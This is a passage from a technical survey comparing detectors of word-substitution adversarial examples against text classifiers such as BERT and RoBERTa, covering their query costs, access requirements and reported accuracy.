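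Zhang and colleagues' detector also replaces masked words. The basic version, MLMD, masks one word at a time, and RoBERTa generates three replacements for each. The victim model classifies every resulting text, and the suspicion score is the share of replacements that change the predicted class. Because RoBERTa was trained on ordinary writing, its replacements tend to turn an altered sentence back into a normal one. On a clean text, they should rarely change the prediction.

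MLMD needs 645 queries to check a film review of 215 words. The improved version, GradMLMD, masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients and so needs 195. Its F1 scores were mostly within half a point of MLMD's. Against TextFooler with BERT as the victim model, GradMLMD reached an F1 of 98.1 on AG-News and 95.1 on IMDB. The defender needs some adversarial examples to pick the threshold that gives the highest F1.

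MLMD's score uses only hard labels. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the victim model, but they use its gradients only to save queries. A defender without gradients could run MLMD with about three times as many queries.

Filling the gaps clearly helps. Without this step, GradMLMD's F1 against PWWS on AG-News fell from 96.2 to 90.5. The benefit of masking words one at a time is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that GradMLMD with the gaps left empty was on average 6.3 points more accurate than GradMask. That advantage comes entirely from the convolutional network. Averaged over their BERT results, GradMask was about 0.3 points ahead.

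### Sharpness-based detection

Masking tests a handful of discrete changes. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, instead shift the word vectors themselves and look for the shift that does the most damage. They define the sharpness at a text x₀ as

max ℓ(x, y*) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where y* is the predicted class and ε limits the size of the shift. The detector approaches this maximum in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, moves the vectors in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls them back if they have gone further than ε:

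x ← Π(x + η · sign(∇ℓ(x, y*)))

Here η is the step size and Π is the operation that pulls the vectors back.

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why the loss should rise faster around adversarial examples. Training lowers the loss around normal texts but doesn't include adversarial ones, and attacks usually stop just across the decision boundary. The second reason wouldn't apply to an adversarial example far from the boundary.

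A fixed number of steps gets closer to the maximum for some texts than for others, which makes the texts' scores hard to compare. The detector therefore estimates how far each search still has to go, shortens its steps accordingly, and stops at the same level of convergence for every text. Without this adjustment, AUC against BERT-Attack on SST-2 dropped from 95.4 to 81.1.

The detector does well on short texts, where RDE struggles. Against TextFooler, its AUC was 92.8 on SST-2, 96.0 on IMDB and 98.8 on AG-News, while Zheng and colleagues measured 80.1, 92.8 and 94.5 for RDE. Yoo and colleagues had obtained higher AUCs for RDE, with 87.7 on SST-2 and 97.7 on IMDB. The detector's AUC is still higher than these on SST-2 but not on IMDB.

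Zheng and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the detector must catch 95% of TextFooler's adversarial examples. At that detection rate, it wrongly flagged 3.9% of clean texts on AG-News, 13.8% on IMDB and 29.6% on SST-2. A detector with a strong AUC can therefore still raise many false alarms on short texts.

The method needs gradients computed repeatedly for every text it checks, at points that don't correspond to any actual sentence. Zheng and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation. They also used adversarial examples from a validation set to choose the settings and thresholds.

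### UAPAD

Computing one shift in advance and using it for every text would be much cheaper. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, do this with a universal perturbation, a single vector δ that changes a model's prediction for most inputs. Their detector, UAPAD, compares the predicted class with and without the shift:

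flag x if f(x) ≠ f(x + wδ)

The weight w is set to 0.5, small enough that most clean texts keep their predicted class while many adversarial examples change class.

The defender can compute δ without the victim model's training data, which is useful because some companies supply a finished model but withhold the customer data used to train it. Gao and colleagues started with texts from an unrelated dataset and adjusted the texts' word vectors until the victim model classified each one with at least 85% confidence. They then used gradients to find δ, a single vector of fixed length that raised the loss across all of these inputs.

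After this set-up, UAPAD needs no gradients. It runs the victim model twice per text, and the two passes can run in parallel. Checking 1,500 SST-2 sentences took 3.58 seconds, versus 3.42 for ordinary classification. But the defender must be able to add δ to the word vectors inside the model, which an ordinary text service doesn't allow because it accepts only words.

UAPAD's accuracy against TextFooler was 95.8% on AG-News, 83.7% on SST-2 and 84.1% on IMDB. The IMDB accuracy is incompatible with the F1 of 72.6 given alongside it. The test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, so an accuracy of 84.1% implies an F1 of at least 81.1.

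A further test that included failed attacks has a more serious problem. The competing detectors' scores are reported as BERT results, but they are almost identical to those that Zheng and colleagues published for successful attacks on RoBERTa. UAPAD's lead in that test therefore can't count as evidence. The "data-free" label also needs qualifying, because although Gao and colleagues say they avoided searching for a better w, they report in their appendix that they used adversarial validation examples to select settings.

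### GPS

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, combine gradients with hidden features and train a classifier on the result. GPS first averages the victim model's last-layer features over all tokens to get a single vector e for the text. It then scores each word by the length of its gradient, added up over the tokens that make up the word:

α_k = Σ ‖∇ℓ‖

The detector masks the 20 highest-scoring words one at a time. For each, it computes the text's new vector e_k and measures how far the direction has changed:

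s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k)

In one example, an attack changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" gave a shift of 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original. The shifts for "film" and "severely" in the altered sentence were 0.010 and 0.012.

Each word now has two numbers, its gradient score and its shift, both set to zero for words outside the top 20. A BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, takes these pairs in text order and classifies the text as adversarial or not. It has only about 257,000 parameters, but training it requires labelled data. For each combination of dataset, attack and victim model, Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 texts, half of them adversarial, and held out a fifth for validation.

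Tuck and Verma tested GPS on three datasets and three attacks, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a newer relative of BERT) as victim models. Averaged over the 18 combinations, accuracy was 88.5% for GPS, 85.7% for sharpness-based detection and 84.2% for TextShield, the detector trained on four kinds of word saliency. They had to rebuild TextShield from its description because its code was not available. GPS did best against the misspellings of DeepWordBug. Against BERT-Attack, whose substitutions fit their context better, sharpness-based detection was more accurate than GPS, at 85.1% compared with 83.2%.

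The running time of GPS depends on K, the number of words it masks. With K between 5 and 50, it took 28 to 249 seconds on texts from BERT-Attack, compared with 51 to 86 seconds for sharpness-based detection and 111 to 233 seconds for TextShield. According to an appendix, TextShield needs five to ten times as much computation as GPS, but their time ranges overlap and the lower ends differ only by a factor of four. GPS saves time only when K is small, but masking five words achieved more than 98% of the performance of masking 50.

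### Do gradients point to the altered words?

GradMask, GradMLMD and GPS all rely on the assumption that large gradients mark the words an attacker has changed. Zhu and colleagues dispute this, arguing that gradients can't separate an attacker's influence from a word's inherent importance.

One possible reason is that the defender sees the wrong label. For example, when TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" in the film review, the victim model's output changed from the correct label, "negative", to "positive". The defender therefore computes gradients for "positive", and these might highlight the words that matter for the wrong label and miss the attacker's changes.

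For a task with two classes, this argument fails. Let d be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class, p the confidence in the predicted class, and e_j the vector of word j. Then:

gradient for the predicted label = −(1 − p) × ∂d/∂e_j

gradient for the other label = p × ∂d/∂e_j

With two classes, a word's gradients under the two labels are multiples of the same vector, and the multipliers are the same for every word in the text. Ranking words by the length of their gradients therefore gives the same order whichever label the defender uses. With three or more classes the order can differ, so using the wrong label could hurt detection on AG-News, which has four.

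The measurements of Tuck and Verma, who compared gradients with random selection and two methods based on attention (the weights with which the network combines information from different words), don't show such harm. Gradients generally ranked the altered words best, as measured by NDCG, which is 1 when all altered words are at the top of the list and falls as they move down. On AG-News, the dataset where the wrong label could matter, gradients scored above 0.7 against TextFooler.

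The broader objection has better support. On Yelp, the 20 words with the largest gradients included more than 80% of the altered words when an attack had changed one to six words. This is impressive, since 20 words are only about an eighth of a typical Yelp review. But even if the list contains all six altered words, the other 14 are original, so gradients find most of the altered words but also flag many that the attack didn't change.

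Both sides can therefore be right, and the effect depends on how a detector uses the list. GradMask hides every word on the list at once, so a longer list removes real meaning along with the tampering. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues got the best results from GradMask with only one or two masked words. GPS and GradMLMD test each word separately, so they can tolerate many unaltered words on the list.

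Locating altered words more accurately may also not be the main reason gradients help GPS. Masking random words produced an average shift 1.88 times as large in adversarial texts as in clean ones, close to the ratio of 1.93 for words chosen by gradient. Adversarial texts therefore seem to be less stable throughout, not just at the altered words. Yet average accuracy with random selection was only 77.5%, 11 points lower than with gradients.

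Part of that gap may come from the gradient scores themselves, which the BiLSTM receives along with the shifts. The random version loses this information because it gives every selected word a score of 1. In a two-class task, the gradients for the predicted label are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the victim model's confidence. This factor is 0.25 at 75% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. The scores therefore reflect the victim model's confidence, which helps the BiLSTM identify adversarial examples near the decision boundary even if the gradients rank the words poorly.

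GradMLMD's evidence for using gradients is weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues used the victim model's answers to find which words their detector could skip, and gradients picked out the same words with 86% overlap. But at least 70% of all words could be skipped, so random selection would have overlapped by about 70% or more. Gradients still reduced the amount of masking needed. Without them, F1 kept rising noticeably until the detector masked about half of the words, whereas GradMLMD needs to mask only 30%.

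### What a substitute model could supply

A defender who can't access a model's internals could train a substitute model on the same task and read the substitute's features or gradients instead. Tuck and Verma suggest this for the gradient ranking in GPS but don't test it. How well it could work depends on what the detector uses the features or gradients for.

| Detector | What it needs from the victim model for each text | Forward passes per text | What a substitute could plausibly supply |
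|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, RDE | Last-layer features, predicted class | 1 | Features, with a change in what the score means |
| GradMask | Gradients, confidence scores | 2 | The word ranking |
| GradMLMD | Gradients, hard labels | 196 for a 215-word review | The word ranking |
| Sharpness-based detection | Gradients at shifted word vectors | One per search step | Little |
| UAPAD | Hard labels for shifted word vectors; gradients during set-up | 2 | The shift δ, but not the shifted prediction |
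| GPS | Gradients, last-layer features | 21 with K = 20 | The word ranking, but not the shifts |

GradMask and GradMLMD are the best candidates for using a substitute model, because they use gradients only to choose which words to examine. The substitute could choose the words, and the victim model would still provide the confidence scores or labels that determine the result. A poor ranking would reduce accuracy somewhat or require some extra queries.

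Sharpness-based detection, UAPAD and GPS measure the instability of the victim model itself. A text just across that model's decision boundary may lie far from a substitute model's boundary. Replacing the gradient ranking in GPS would remove its need for gradients, but it would still need access to the victim model's last layer, where it measures shifts.

A substitute model would change what RDE measures. Suppose the attack doesn't fool the substitute, which places a hostile review among the negative ones. If RDE used the substitute's own prediction, the review would look normal. If it used the victim model's prediction, "positive", the review would look very unusual, and RDE would flag it. RDE would then be measuring disagreement between the two models, so it would also flag clean texts on which they differ.

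MDRE offers some evidence that a detector can work with features from models other than the victim. It takes only predicted classes from the victim model and computes distances in the feature spaces of separate language models. When Zheng and colleagues tested it against TextFooler on IMDB, its accuracy was 84.3%, about the same as RDE's 83.2%. But unlike RDE, MDRE needs labelled adversarial examples for training.

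## Detectors that query the victim model many times

A defender who can't read gradients can still find out how much the victim model depends on each word by removing the word, querying the model again and comparing the answers. This measures the effect of an actual edit, whereas a gradient predicts the effect of a small change in the word's vector. The main drawback is that testing every word takes one query per word, while a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

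These measurements are useful because the model's prediction changes more easily on adversarial text than on clean text. A clean review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so its predicted class tends to stay the same when one word is removed. An attack changes just enough words to change the prediction, so removing or replacing one of those words often restores the original class.

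### Removing one word at a time

WDR (word-level differential reaction), the detector of Mosca and colleagues, measures the reaction in logits. Let y* be the class that the victim model predicts for the text x. The detector replaces word x_i with a token that stands for an unknown word and reads the new logits f(x \ x_i). The word's score is

WDR(x_i) = f(x \ x_i)_y* − max f(x \ x_i)_y over all y ≠ y*

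The score is negative if removing the word changes the predicted class, and positive if it doesn't. The formula uses only a difference between logits, so confidence scores are enough to compute it.

The table shows the scores for the earlier hostile film review ("absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen") before and after the attack replaced "worst" and "sick".

| Word removed | Original review | Altered review |
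|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Without "tough", the logits are 2.14 for "negative" and −1.50 for "positive", so the score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. Removing either of the attacker's words restores the correct class, but the original review stays negative even without "worst". Removing "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, lowers the score by 3.23 in the altered review and by only 0.03 in the original, so the instability extends beyond the altered words, as in the tests of GPS.

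For a text of L words, WDR needs L + 1 queries, one for the original text and one for each word. It sorts the scores, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues used 29 trees, each at most three levels deep. The six types of classifier they compared had F1 scores between 90.4 and 92.4, so the choice mattered little. The first three scores in the sorted list influenced XGBoost most, which fits their observation that changing two or three words is usually enough for an attack.

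Scoring the 3,000 labelled reviews used to train XGBoost takes about 650,000 queries, at 215 words per review. Generating the adversarial half of those reviews takes additional queries.

At its default threshold, WDR caught 95.2% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 10.5% of clean texts. Lowering the threshold raised the detection rate to 98.4%, but it also raised the false positive rate to 17.7%, and the share of flagged texts that were adversarial fell from about 90% to 85%. Mosca and colleagues report that precision fell by less than two points, but their figures match an average of the precision for the clean and adversarial classes.

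Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, use deletions without training a classifier. Their detector deletes each word and records the drop in the victim model's confidence in the predicted class y:

s_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i)

TextFooler ranks words in almost the same way, so the detector repeats the attacker's opening step. It then combines the scores into an entropy:

H = −Σ |s_i| log |s_i|

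Adversarial texts contain many words with a large score, including irrelevant ones, while most clean texts contain few or none, so a high H suggests that a text is adversarial.

The scores don't add up to 1, so H isn't an entropy in the usual sense, and very large scores add little to it. With natural logarithms, a word with a score of 0.1 contributes 0.23, but a word whose removal cuts confidence by 0.96 contributes only 0.04. Many moderately important words therefore raise H more than a single decisive one does. Shen and colleagues write H as a sum but presumably average it over the words, since they get nearly the same value from a small sample of words as from the whole text.

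On Amazon product reviews, TextDefense caught 96% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 12% of clean texts. Shen and colleagues also ran it on three online sentiment classifiers, with access only to their outputs, and measured AUCs between 82.4 and 94.7. This is direct evidence that such a detector can work from outside a service. But the services were too slow to attack directly, so the adversarial examples came from attacks on another model.

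### Replacing one word at a time

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, which may itself change the model's prediction. Replacing the word avoids this but takes more queries, because the detector tries several replacements for each word.

Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023), in *VoteTRANS*, take the replacements from an existing attack program such as PWWS. VoteTRANS uses the program's synonyms and constraints without running the attack itself. It can also consult support models, which are other classifiers trained for the same task. The algorithm works as follows:

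1. The victim model classifies the text and returns a label Y.
2. VoteTRANS takes one word, puts each of its synonyms into the text in turn, and discards the versions that break the attack program's constraints.
3. The victim model and any support models label each remaining version, and every label counts as one vote.
4. If another label gets at least as many votes as Y, VoteTRANS flags the text and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next word.
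5. If Y wins the vote for every word, the text counts as clean.

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "test wireless public transport" to "tryout radiocommunication public transport", and a news classifier changed its label from science and technology to business. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the classifier predicts the correct label again, and the vote goes against "business".

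VoteTRANS needs no training data and can work with hard labels alone. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested it against PWWS attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with RoBERTa as the support model. F1 was 96.9 on IMDB, 95.3 on AG-News and 83.8 on short review sentences. The detector drew its synonyms from the same program as the attack, which gave it an advantage. On the longer texts, however, it did almost as well when the programs differed.

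For some short texts, replacing a single word often changes the model's prediction even before an attack. DistilBERT correctly classified a sentence about children being "occupied for 72 minutes" as negative, but 29 of 39 single-word replacements changed the prediction to positive. After the attack changed "children" to "child", only one of 42 replacements changed the prediction, so VoteTRANS missed the attack. Original texts with such easily changed predictions accounted for 40.7% of VoteTRANS's errors on short reviews.

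In the worst case, VoteTRANS makes N × M × K predictions, where N is the number of words, M the number of synonyms per word and K the number of models. With PWWS synonyms and one support model, M averages 10.7 and K is 2. Texts average 42.6 words in AG-News and 241.9 in IMDB.

| Predictions per text | AG-News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 910.6 | 5,165.6 |
| Measured, testing all words | 216.3 | 1,151.3 |
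| Measured, testing only the most important words | 32.0 (12% of words) | 61.1 (5% of words) |

The constraints and early stopping keep the measured counts below the worst case. All of these counts include queries to the support model, which labels the same versions as the victim model. The victim model therefore receives half of the queries, about 108 on AG-News and 576 on IMDB when VoteTRANS tests every word.

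The bottom row must leave out the queries used to find the most important words, because this ranking takes one query per word and the row lists only 32.0 queries for texts that average 42.6 words. With the ranking included, the total is about 60 queries per text on AG-News and 270 on IMDB. The IMDB total is more than the 243 queries WDR would need for a review of the same length. The ranking also requires confidence scores, so a defender with only hard labels can't use it.

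VoteTRANS needs more predictions for a clean text than for an adversarial one because it can flag an adversarial text at the first lost vote but has to test every word before it can pass a clean one. With RoBERTa as the support model, it took 0.37 seconds for an adversarial film review and 17.52 seconds for a clean one. The measured prediction counts come from tests with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. If they are averages over all these texts and are proportional to running time, a clean review takes about 2,250 predictions and a clean news item about 410. Most texts that a real service receives are clean, so its average number of predictions per text would be close to these figures.

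With a support model, VoteTRANS can also flag a text because the two models disagree, even if no word replacement changes either model's label. Suppose the victim model labels every version of a text "business" and RoBERTa labels every version "science and technology". The vote is tied at the first word, so VoteTRANS flags the text. This helps to explain why adding RoBERTa reduced the detection time for adversarial film reviews from 0.67 to 0.37 seconds. A defender could get part of the benefit by comparing the two models' labels for the unchanged text, which takes one query to each model, but this would also flag clean texts on which the models disagree.

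MLMD, the basis of GradMLMD, tries three RoBERTa replacements for each word, so a text of L words takes 3L + 1 queries, including the one for the original prediction. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* and compared its label count with a classifier trained on confidence scores.

They conclude that the scores add little to the labels. This holds for most of their tests, but not for a convolutional network trained on IMDB, where XGBoost with sorted scores was 2.5 to 4.0 points more accurate than the label count, depending on the attack. XGBoost has to be trained on labelled adversarial examples, whereas the label count needs only a threshold.

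### Changing many words at once

A detector that tests one word at a time needs more queries as texts get longer, but a detector that changes many words in each query can use the same number for any text.

Wang, Xiong and He (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, reason that an attacker's word replacements work together, so disturbing some of them should break the attack. They tested this on news items by hiding 40% of the words at random. A convolutional network still classified more than 90% of the clean texts correctly and recovered the correct label for half of the adversarial ones. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them because it preserved more of the meaning.

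Their detector makes 25 copies of the text. For news items, it sets aside the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, then replaces 60% of the words in each copy with random synonyms. It adds up the logits from all the copies and flags the text if the class with the highest total differs from the original prediction:

flag x if argmax_y f(x)_y ≠ argmax_y Σ f(x_i)_y

The method needs 26 queries, including the original prediction. Confidence scores are enough here too. Within each copy, the logarithm of a class's confidence score differs from its logit by the same amount for every class, so adding up the logarithms gives the same winning class as adding up the logits.

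The copies don't have to read well. In one example, TextFooler had changed a report on a browser flaw so that a classifier labelled it world news with 54.2% confidence. One of the detector's copies replaced "puts users at risk" with "blue users at risk", but across the copies together, the classifier gave the correct label with 93.6% confidence.

The detector's F1 averaged 96.5 on IMDB and 92.1 on AG-News against five attacks on BERT. Wang and colleagues trained nothing, but they did use adversarial examples for tuning, comparing settings on news items attacked with TextFooler. Accuracy was already stable with about ten copies, which would reduce the number of queries to 11.

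ADDMU, by Yin and colleagues, combines random masking with a test of the victim model itself. They designed it for far-boundary examples, where the confidence in the predicted class gives no warning. The masking part makes 100 copies of the text, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the tokens hidden. It then averages the confidence that the model has lost in its original prediction y:

DU(x) = (1/100) Σ (1 − p_y(x_i))

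Yin and colleagues call this data uncertainty. For model uncertainty, ADDMU runs the model ten times with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network in each pass, here 20% of its units. MU(x) is the variance of the confidence scores across the ten passes, averaged over the classes.

To combine the two measures, ADDMU compares each with its values on clean texts. Let q_d be the share of clean texts with at least as much data uncertainty, and q_m the same for model uncertainty. The combined score is

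log q = log q_m + log q_d

If 5% of clean texts have model uncertainty at least as high as a given text's, and 2% have data uncertainty at least as high, then q for that text is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. A lower q makes a text more suspicious.

These steps take 110 passes, plus the original prediction. The number for BERT is probably higher, because Yin and colleagues also average the model uncertainty over ten masked versions of the text. If each version gets ten dropout passes, the total is about 200.

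A defender who sees only the model's outputs can't run all of ADDMU, although Yin and colleagues describe it as using only those outputs. Part of the detector needs dropout, which a text service normally switches off after training and a customer can't switch back on. The masking part would still work. Against TextFooler, it alone caught 98.9% of adversarial examples on AG-News at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 99.2% for the full detector. Detection fell further on SST-2, from 67.1% to 60.6%.

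The table compares how many times each detector queries the victim model, including the query for the original prediction. The VoteTRANS figures are the measured counts for all words, scaled to text length, and they exclude queries to the support model.

| Detector | 215-word review | 20-word sentence | What it needs from the victim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 216 | 21 | Confidence scores |
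| TextDefense, all words | 216 | 21 | Confidence scores |
| VoteTRANS, all words | About 510 | About 50 | Hard labels |
| MLMD | 646 | 61 | Hard labels |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | 26 | 26 | Confidence scores |
| ADDMU | At least 111 | At least 111 | Confidence scores and control of dropout |

Changing many words at once saves most on long texts. For a 20-word sentence, Randomized Substitution and Vote needs more queries than WDR.

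### Ways to cut queries

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to test fewer words, but how well this works depends on what the detector measures. If it has to find an altered word, a random sample can easily miss it. If an attack has changed two words in a long review, testing a random half of the words has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them, and testing a tenth has only a 19% chance. This is consistent with the results for MLMD, whose accuracy rose as it masked a larger share of the words.

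TextDefense's performance drops much less because it measures instability across the whole text. On Amazon reviews, which average 88 words, its AUC was 97.5 with all words, 96.5 with ten random words and 94.4 with two, which requires only three queries.

VoteTRANS tests the most important words first. Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that this order gave better results than a random one at every share of words they tried, especially the smallest. The table shows how the share of words tested affected detection of PWWS attacks on a convolutional network trained on IMDB.

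| Share of words tested | Adversarial examples caught | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 81.6% | 89.1 | 0.28 seconds |
| 10% | 97.6% | 96.6 | 0.91 seconds |
| 100% | 98.8% | 95.4 | 8.94 seconds |

Testing every word took almost ten times as long as testing 10% of them and lowered F1. Each additional word tested gives VoteTRANS another chance to flag a clean text by mistake. Judging from the reported figures, the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 8%, while detection improved by only 1.2 points. On the shorter AG-News texts, F1 kept rising slightly, from 95.4 with 19% of the words to 96.5 with all of them.

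The published version of VoteTRANS collects all the votes for a word before counting them, so early stopping saves little on clean texts. It could stop collecting votes for a word once more than half of the possible votes had gone to the original label, because the remaining votes couldn't change the result. On clean texts, where most votes agree, this would save up to nearly half of the predictions.

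MLMD could also skip some queries. RoBERTa will sometimes put back the original word, particularly in predictable sentences. The text is then unchanged, so the defender already has the victim model's output for it.

Running a detector's queries in parallel reduces waiting time but not computation. An attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing the next replacement, whereas a detector can prepare all its edited texts in advance and send them together. Zhang and colleagues suggest running several copies of the victim model to process the texts in parallel. However, sending everything at once rules out early stopping, because the victim model processes every text before the detector can use the first answer. Sending the texts in batches, starting with those that edit the most important words, would be a reasonable compromise.

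A defender can also reduce the computation each query takes. For large victim models, Shen and colleagues recommend running TextDefense on a small substitute, citing their tests with transferred attacks. In those tests, they made adversarial examples on one model, kept those that also fooled a second model, and ran the detector on the second. These tests therefore don't cover a substitute that the attack doesn't fool. Such a substitute may classify the altered text correctly and with stable confidence, so TextDefense would detect nothing unusual.

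## Detectors that need no adversarial training data, no inside access and few queries

Most of the detectors in the previous section use their queries to find out which words the prediction depends on. A detector can instead look for suspicious words with an outside resource, such as a language model or a table of word frequencies, and then it needs only one extra query to the victim model, or none. Perplexity scoring, FGWS and RTD-Guard take this approach, and all three work without training on adversarial examples or access to the victim model's internals.

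### Perplexity scoring

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how poor these predictions are on average. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

If the language model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The detector flags texts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, on the theory that word substitutions make writing less natural. It never queries the victim model, so a company could check a text before sending it to a paid service.

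Yoo and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on attacks against BERT. The table gives TPR10, with AUC in brackets. Random guessing would give a TPR10 of 10%.

| Attack | IMDB | AG-News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 48.7% (76.9) | 75.7% (91.0) | 31.7% (73.1) |
| PWWS | 37.8% (71.7) | 70.8% (89.5) | 29.2% (73.4) |
| BAE | 27.0% (67.3) | 31.2% (73.0) | 22.2% (67.0) |
| TF-adj | 24.5% (67.9) | 32.8% (73.3) | Not tested |

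They judged the method inadequate as a detector, which seems right. One problem is that perplexity averages over the whole text. Suppose an attack changes five words in a 161-word review and makes each 55 times less likely. The average log probability then falls by about 0.12, which raises perplexity by only 13%. Perplexity varies far more than that among clean reviews, because some people write polished prose and others use slang or make typos. News items have a more uniform style, which may be why perplexity works best on AG-News.

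Perplexity scoring is also much worse at detecting careful attacks, such as BAE and TF-adj, than clumsy ones. BAE uses words predicted by BERT, and GPT-2 tends to assign these words a high probability too. TF-adj's strict rules allow only small changes.

### FGWS

FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) looks for rare words instead of unlikely sentences. Mozes and colleagues found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. On IMDb, the words that the PWWS attack replaced typically occurred about 990 times in the training set, and their substitutes about 80 times.

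This gap arises because a common word has few equally common synonyms, so almost any attack that uses a thesaurus will introduce rare words. The attacker's search for harmful words doesn't explain the gap, because the typical frequency fell even further, from about 2,000 to 30, when Mozes and colleagues swapped random words for random synonyms.

FGWS checks a text as follows:

1. It looks up φ(x), the logarithm of how often each word x occurs in the victim model's training set, and selects every word with φ(x) below a cutoff δ.
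2. For each selected word, it collects the synonyms in WordNet and the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a published table of word vectors. Mozes and colleagues used six neighbours for IMDb and eight for SST-2.
3. It picks the most frequent of these candidates and substitutes it if it is more common than the original word.
4. The victim model classifies the original text X and the rewritten text X′. If y is the predicted class for X, FGWS flags the text when

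f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the clean validation texts.

FGWS makes all its substitutions in one rewritten text, so it needs only two queries however long the text is, one for the original and one for the rewritten version. Nguyen-Son and colleagues later obscured this by giving FGWS and WDR a single running time, although WDR makes one query per word. Mozes and colleagues used adversarial examples for FGWS, but only to choose δ. It is therefore not quite right to say that FGWS has to train on adversarial text, as Nguyen-Son and colleagues do, or to class it as data-free, as Zhu and colleagues do.

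In one example, PWWS changed "smart sweet" to "impertinent odoriferous" in a line praising a romantic comedy, and RoBERTa classified the line as negative with 56.3% confidence. After FGWS changed both words back, that confidence fell to 0.1%.

The same procedure can damage clean text. In one SST-2 sentence, FGWS changed "tony hawk skating video" to "kevin pitch skating video" and "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music", and the victim model's confidence in "negative" dropped from 83.6% to 34.3%. Names are often rare and have no real synonyms. GloVe also places words close together when they appear in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. In a clean film review, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" just before the word "recommend", which helped turn a positive prediction negative.

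FGWS also misses attacks that use fairly common words. A genetic attack changed "old" to "ancient" in a review of a horror film. "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the IMDb training set, so it probably didn't count as rare. FGWS changed nothing in the review, so the classifier's confidence couldn't fall. Misspelled words often have no synonyms to choose from, which is why Zhang and colleagues left FGWS out of their tests on character-level attacks.

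To find out whether frequency matters, Mozes and colleagues built a simpler detector that replaces only words missing from the training set, choosing replacements at random from related words. Against PWWS attacks on a convolutional network, its F1 was 45.4 on IMDb, compared with 83.9 for FGWS. On SST-2 the gap was much smaller, at 55.1 and 63.9. Their word counts for attacks on RoBERTa fit this pattern. On SST-2, the difference in frequency between the original words and PWWS's substitutes shrinks from 0.9 to 0.4 standard deviations when they exclude substitutes that never occur in the training set. On IMDb it barely changes. With a small training set, then, FGWS relies heavily on words the victim model hasn't seen in training.

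At stricter thresholds, with false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS still caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of adversarial examples on IMDb, depending on the attack and the rate, and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2.

It also needs a table of word frequencies, the requirement that is easiest to overlook. Mozes and colleagues counted words in the victim model's training set, which the customer of a closed service can't do. A customer could count words in a similar public collection instead. This would probably work for very rare words like "odoriferous", but would be less reliable for words that are common in general but rare in the service's training data.

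### RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses ELECTRA's discriminator instead of the frequency table. RTD stands for replaced token detection, the task the discriminator was trained on. A second network, the generator, supplied replacement tokens, and the discriminator learned to recognise them. If the generator happened to guess the original token, that token was labelled "original".

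For each token x_i of an input, the unmodified discriminator gives a probability p_i that someone has replaced the token. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which gives a new text x^m, and queries the victim model with both versions. If c is the predicted class for the original input, the suspicion score is

S(x) = (f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)²

RTD-Guard flags the text if S(x) exceeds 0.09.

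One of their examples is a news item about an e-mail scam that targeted the head of a police fraud squad. The victim model correctly classified it as science and technology with a confidence of 0.97. After an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", the model classified it as world news with a confidence of 0.54. ELECTRA flagged all three altered words, along with an unaltered "chief" in the headline. With these words masked, the model again chose science and technology, with a confidence of 0.96. Its confidence in world news therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.04. This drop of at least 0.50 gives a score of at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

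RTD-Guard doesn't have to find every altered word. In a sports item, an attack had changed eleven words and RTD-Guard masked only five of them, yet confidence in the correct class returned to 0.98. Zhu and colleagues, like Wang, Xiong and He, attribute this to the way an attack's substitutions work together.

Unlike perplexity, ELECTRA scores each token separately and uses the context on both sides, so a single odd word can stand out even in a long review. The query with the masked text then filters out odd but harmless words, since masking an unusual surname in a film review should hardly change the prediction. It is unclear how much this second step contributes, because Zhu and colleagues' ablations don't include a version that uses ELECTRA's scores alone.

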